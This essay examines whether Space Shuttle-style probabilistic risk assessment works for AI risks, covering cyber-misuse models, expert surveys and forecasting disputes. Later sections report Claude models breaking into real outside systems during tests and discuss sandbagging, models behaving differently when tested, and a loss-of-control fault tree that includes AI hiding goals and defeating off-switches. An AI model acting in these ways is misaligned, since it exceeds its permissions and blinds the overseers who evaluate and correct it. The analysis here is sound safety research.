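SaferAI has tried its method on cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They calculated the expected loss from each kind, in dollars per year, by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

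One of the nine is ransomware against small companies, in which criminals break in through internet-facing software, then steal and lock data for ransom. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of getting in, then a 1 in 5 chance of spreading through the network, then a 1 in 10 chance of locking the data. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100 chance that an attempt succeeds. If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year and each success costs $500,000, the expected loss is 100 × 20 × 1/100 × $500,000, or $10 million a year.

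That is the baseline without help from AI. If AI brings in 20 percent more groups, doubles the attempts each one makes and raises the success rate by 50 percent, the loss becomes 1.2 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.6 times as large, or $36 million, even though no single factor more than doubles.

For the real model, the analysts took the baseline from crime statistics, case studies and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they used expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities from specialists when data are scarce. They showed nine cybersecurity experts tasks from two hacking benchmarks and asked what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI that could complete them. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. A computer drew many random combinations of values from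 the experts' ranges, which gave a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. But the human experts had worked on only the ransomware scenario. For the others, the analysts had a language model play five experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers. When they compared the two methods on ransomware, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The humans' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's.

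Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. They published them to help experts find exactly where they disagree, much as Feynman did with slips of paper.

### What 272 experts estimated

The broadest recent set of numbers comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks over the following five years. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their estimates after seeing other people's reasons. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something intangible like democracy.

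If governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five stayed above 10 percent and all 24 were at 5 percent or more. These are the average estimates for four of the risks they rated most severe:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With precautions |
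|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The intervals show how uncertain the panel's average is, not how far the experts might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues say the percentages summarize beliefs and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies. The experts also gave these probabilities directly, without calculating them from the steps of a scenario, so the survey is closer to Feynman's questions than to NASA's PRA.

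The survey counts either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, but the financial loss is much less severe. The severity scale in PRA for AI treats one death as roughly equivalent to $10 million in damage, so $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the survey's other threshold. An expert who gave a risk a 20 percent chance of catastrophe may have been thinking mostly of financial losses.

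It would also be wrong to combine the percentages into one chance of catastrophe, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns. The categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. But if the same few events accounted for all the estimates, the total could be as low as the largest one, 21.5 percent.

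Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said that people would consider risks this high intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. His comparison is the same kind as Rogero's, but with a shorter time limit and a broader definition of disaster.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Part of the gap arises because one tournament counted only events that killed around 800 million people. As with NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000, people can seem to disagree enormously about a risk partly because they are estimating the chances of different events.

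## Does a method built for the Shuttle carry over to AI?

A common objection to using PRA for AI is that nobody can list every way an AI system might cause a catastrophe. NASA's analysts couldn't list every way to lose a Shuttle either, and their experience gives some idea of how much a risk model can miss.

### What the Shuttle models missed

Benjamin and colleagues use the term "unknown or underappreciated scenario" for a route to failure that a risk model leaves out or rates far too low. They argue that PRA is good at finding disasters that arise when several components fail together, but poor at finding those in which one part of a system affects another in a way nobody designed. For example, Challenger's booster burned into the fuel tank, and foam from Columbia's tank broke its wing. Engineers rarely discover such interactions by testing each part separately, and full test flights cost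 too much to repeat often.

Engineers knew before the accidents that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. Government Executive's *Warning Signals* (2004) lists six earlier foam strikes of the type that destroyed Columbia, starting in 1983. NASA dismissed the third as an "accepted risk", did not notice the fourth or fifth, and did not class the sixth as an anomaly, though it came three months before Columbia's last launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers had assumed the Shuttle was robust because earlier flights had succeeded, and that they had come to see lost foam as a maintenance problem between flights rather than a danger to the crew.

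The risk model of the time would not have corrected them. *Reliability Analysis Technique Comparison, as Applied to the Space Shuttle* (Keisner, 2003) reproduces the top of the 1995 fault tree, which puts the total risk at 1 in 131 and has branches for the engines, orbiter, boosters, tank and landing. The part shown has no separate branch for foam strikes. The analysts may have counted them under failures of the orbiter's thermal protection, but that entire item came to only 1 in 840, and NASA's 2006 model put debris strikes during ascent alone at 1 in 250. So the 1995 model either left foam out or rated its risk at less than a third of the later figure.

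Even with the hindsight of the Columbia accident, NASA did not fully understand why foam came off the tank. It happened again on the next flight, and SpaceNews (2005) quotes NASA's Wayne Hale admitting that "we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss".

Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much risk such scenarios add. They compared the early risk of several systems with the part of it that came from known causes, or that an earlier study had calculated:

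| System | Actual early risk as a multiple of known risk |
|---|---|
| Delta rocket | about 1 |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
| Shuttle, just before Challenger | about 5 |
| Nuclear reactors (core melting) | 4 to 10 |
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | about 10 |

Delta did well because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The Soviet engineers behind Molniya and Soyuz worked under extreme time pressure. For a new system with unfamiliar technology, a tight schedule and managers who rank cost or speed at least as high as safety, Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin of about four times the calculated risk, or up to nine times under extreme time pressure. A calculated risk of 1 in 500 would become about 1 in 100 with the first margin and up to 1 in 50 with the second.

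NASA had no such rule, although it routinely required reserves for cost and weight. In 2014 its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned about the Space Launch System and Orion, the agency's next crewed rocket and capsule. Benjamin and colleagues quote the panel as saying that the actual risk, especially on early flights, "could be significantly higher than the calculated or 'advertised' risk". The panel wanted a healthy margin between the calculated figure and the safety threshold.

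### Does a margin work for AI?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, explains why the problem is worse for AI. PRA assumes that analysts can identify and specify most failures in advance. According to the paper, this holds in aerospace and nuclear power but not for the most advanced AI, which people can use for almost anything in almost any setting. The Shuttle's history suggests that the assumption holds less well in aerospace than the paper claims.

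The bigger difference may be in how engineers find the missing scenarios. Benjamin and colleagues found that a new launch vehicle's risk typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed hidden problems after they caused trouble. The researchers would drop the margin entirely after 125 flights if the risk had leveled off. AI developers often replace a model within months, so experience with one version may not apply to the next. And if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to fix the cause. AI fits the description of a new technology that companies are quickly scaling up beyond what they understand, which would put it near the top of the range of margins. But there is no reason to think a margin of nine is enough.

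The best reply is that a missing scenario can only add to the total risk. If the pathways in the model already exceed a risk threshold, finding more of them won't make the system acceptable. So the objection is strong against a developer who offers a low calculated risk as reassurance, but much weaker against an estimate already above the threshold. An incomplete model can also be much better than none. Just before Challenger, a PRA would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about five, while management's figure was too low by a factor of about 10,000.

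### A catastrophe with no flight record

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to defend a probability to a skeptic, and that none works for human extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is by induction from similar past cases. Car insurers can do this because they have records of many similar drivers. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

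A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that could end civilization, but they have observed thousands of small ones and know enough physics to extrapolate to the large ones. Forecasters have no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

That leaves subjective judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants argued for months, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38 percent for the median forecasting specialist. The AI experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least 100 times the specialists' lower-quartile estimate.

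We can't tell from forecasters' track records whose estimate of AI risk is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives an answer below 1 percent. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that this person did worse than someone without that floor.

Price replies that the difference between AI and Challenger "is one of degree". Nobody had run large statistical trials of the Shuttle, and assessors often have to work with rough, disputed probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgments. Price sees no alternative to using such probabilities when doing nothing is also a choice.

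Narayanan and Kapoor use almost the same words, calling the lack of similar cases "a matter of degree, not kind", but the difference in degree is large. The record of solid-rocket flights that Feynman used was long enough to put the historical failure rate between about 1 in 29 and 1 in 20 with 95 percent confidence. The remaining uncertainty was how much better NASA's boosters were than the average rocket, and Feynman's allowances for that lowered the estimate only by a factor of four. People forecasting extinction from AI have no historical rate to adjust. Price also grants that the Thiokol engineers had designed the boosters whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody had yet built the kind of AI that worries people most.

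Much of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone who wants governments to restrict AI, because such policies limit people's freedom, while Price puts it on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger. Both positions depend on judgments about probability. Price answers the worry about chasing tiny risks by arguing that the claimed risks from AI are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor distrust those estimates. They think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about something unprecedented.

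But their objection is narrower than the title suggests. They accept forecasts of AI's progress on specific tasks, and say that even forecasts of extinction may help companies make their own decisions. So their position allows a developer to estimate its own risks, but they would object if a government then banned a model because of the result.

### AI incidents as precursors

When disasters are rare, near misses can sometimes supply the missing data. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, give the example of an asteroid with a 0.4 percent chance of hitting Earth each year. A century of records would have a 67 percent chance of containing no hit, which might suggest that the risk was zero. Records of asteroids that passed close by would give a better estimate.

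AI developers disclosed several incidents in 2026 that look like precursors. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These cases show that a barrier between a test and the outside world can fail, and that a model may then do real damage that no one intended.

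It is much harder to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from there. Astronomers can use geometry to work out how many near passes to expect for each hit, but nobody knows how many break-ins of this kind to expect for each catastrophe, or whether break-ins lead to catastrophes at all. Even to calculate how often the barrier fails, an analyst would need to know how many tests ran without trouble, whereas NASA already knew how many times the Shuttle had flown.

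Jackson and colleagues list further problems with incident reports. Developers may publicize their successes more than their failures, reports often omit which tools or abilities the AI used, and it can be hard to tell what the AI did and what a person did. The incidents are still good evidence that particular steps toward harm can happen, so a risk model should include those steps. If developers published the number of tests, the incidents could also help estimate how often each step happens. But precursors don't help if the people in charge class them as routine, as happened with the six foam strikes.

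### When the system can recognize a test

A Shuttle booster burns the same way whether or not engineers are measuring it, but an AI system may be able to tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently in each. It might perform badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow rules in tests that it would break elsewhere. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that in mature industries the system under assessment "cannot actively subvert the assessment itself".

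If a booster passes 300 independent, realistic tests, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 1 time in 100. But if there is a 1 in 10 chance that an AI system would behave well in every test and badly in use, passing 300 tests can't lower that chance, because such a system would pass any number of tests of the same kind.

Safeguards may fail together for the same reason, as the two O-rings did in the cold. Three independent checks that each miss a problem 1 time in 10 will all miss it 1 time in 1,000. But if an AI system has learned to get past one check in a way that also works on the other two, the chance that all three miss the problem is closer to 1 in 10.

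An assessor can add this possibility to the fault tree as an event in which the system had a dangerous ability and the tests missed it. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the probability of that event. This is hard because the estimate has to come from something other than the tests, such as research into how the model works internally or close monitoring of its real use. More realistic tests should also help, as long as the system can't recognize them as tests.

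Test results are still worth having, because a system that completes a hacking task in a test is certainly capable of it. A failure is much less reliable evidence, since the system may still be able to complete the task. This objection is probably more serious than the others, because it weakens developers' main source of new data. It matters most for estimates of loss of control, where the worry is that a system will work against the people supervising it.

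### How a fault tree arrived at 1 in 8

A preprint posted in June 2026 shows what can happen when someone builds the fault tree anyway. It puts the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8 percent, or about 1 in 8. The model has six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. The analysis multiplies each threat's starting probability by the chance that all its barriers fail, then adds up the results. These are its central values:

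| Threat | Starting probability | Chance that all barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI hides goals its developers don't share | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's bad goals become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats its off-switches | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People use AI as a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

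The contributions add up to 12.4 percent before rounding. The published figure is slightly higher because it comes from a simulation that draws each input at random from a range.

The model's result depends entirely on its inputs, and many of those are little more than guesses. One input is that attempts to confine a self-improving AI would fail 60 percent of the time. That figure rests partly on online discussions of a role-playing exercise in which someone tries to persuade a human guard to release an AI. For several other inputs, according to the notes, the cited source doesn't contain the number. Some inputs also draw on experts' overall estimates of AI catastrophe, so it isn't surprising or very informative that the result agrees with expert opinion.

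The preprint's 90 percent interval, 11.3 to 14.4 percent, is narrow because the simulation draws its 23 inputs independently, so high values for some tend to cancel low values for others. But experts who share a mistaken assumption could easily be wrong in the same direction on every input. The total would be about 4 percent if all the inputs were at the bottom of their stated ranges and about 30 percent if they were all at the top.

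The model also assumes that the barriers fail independently. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their stated failure rates allow, the total would be about 38 percent. The interval is narrow because repeated runs of the simulation with the same assumptions give similar results, so it doesn't measure how much anyone knows about AI.

### Is a bad number worse than none?

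Beard and colleagues describe an even larger problem with simple models. Two groups of researchers used the same model to estimate the risk that influenza experiments would start a pandemic. The model multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape and spread, and the two groups' answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

People who calculate a risk can choose inputs that suit them, as NASA did in the Galileo studies. In *Beyond the Triplet*, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) argue that when the consequences of a technology are very uncertain, a risk assessment may help to promote it. Once people call a danger a "risk", they tend to assume that some amount of it is acceptable, and the danger can remain in place during a long analysis. A single total also hides the difference between frequent small harms and a rare disaster.

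Collman and colleagues reply that AI developers already make these judgments without stating them. A company that keeps building more powerful models has implicitly decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. Collman and colleagues think the main reason to publish a number is that critics would then dispute it.

For example, because the preprint lists the inputs to its 1-in-8 estimate, anyone with a calculator can reproduce the answer, find the weak assumptions and see what happens when they change. Nobody could do that with a statement that the risk is "acceptable". *PRA In Design*, by Youngblood, Dezfuli and Siu, argues that analysts of rockets and reactors can't check the predicted rate of a very rare disaster against experience, but they can check intermediate results, such as how often two particular parts fail together.

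This reply works only if people who quote the number also state its assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent. People can repeat a figure like that for years without asking where it came from.

The method also works better for some dangers than for others. Cyberattacks happen often, and investigators know the usual steps. Analysts can estimate each step, compare the predicted losses with later ones and correct the model, as SaferAI's researchers hope to do. Several problems still make this difficult, though better data could reduce them. Jackson and colleagues note that reports of damage vary widely, and that it will become hard to find a baseline of attacks without AI once most attackers use it. Most models also treat their inputs as independent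 without good reason, and a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related.

Loss of control of an AI system has no baseline of past cases and no agreed list of steps leading to it, and the system may behave differently in tests than in use. Analysts can estimate how often some of the steps occur, such as a model getting around a restriction or a monitor failing to catch it. At present, an overall probability like 1 in 8 is mainly useful as a summary of the assumptions behind it.
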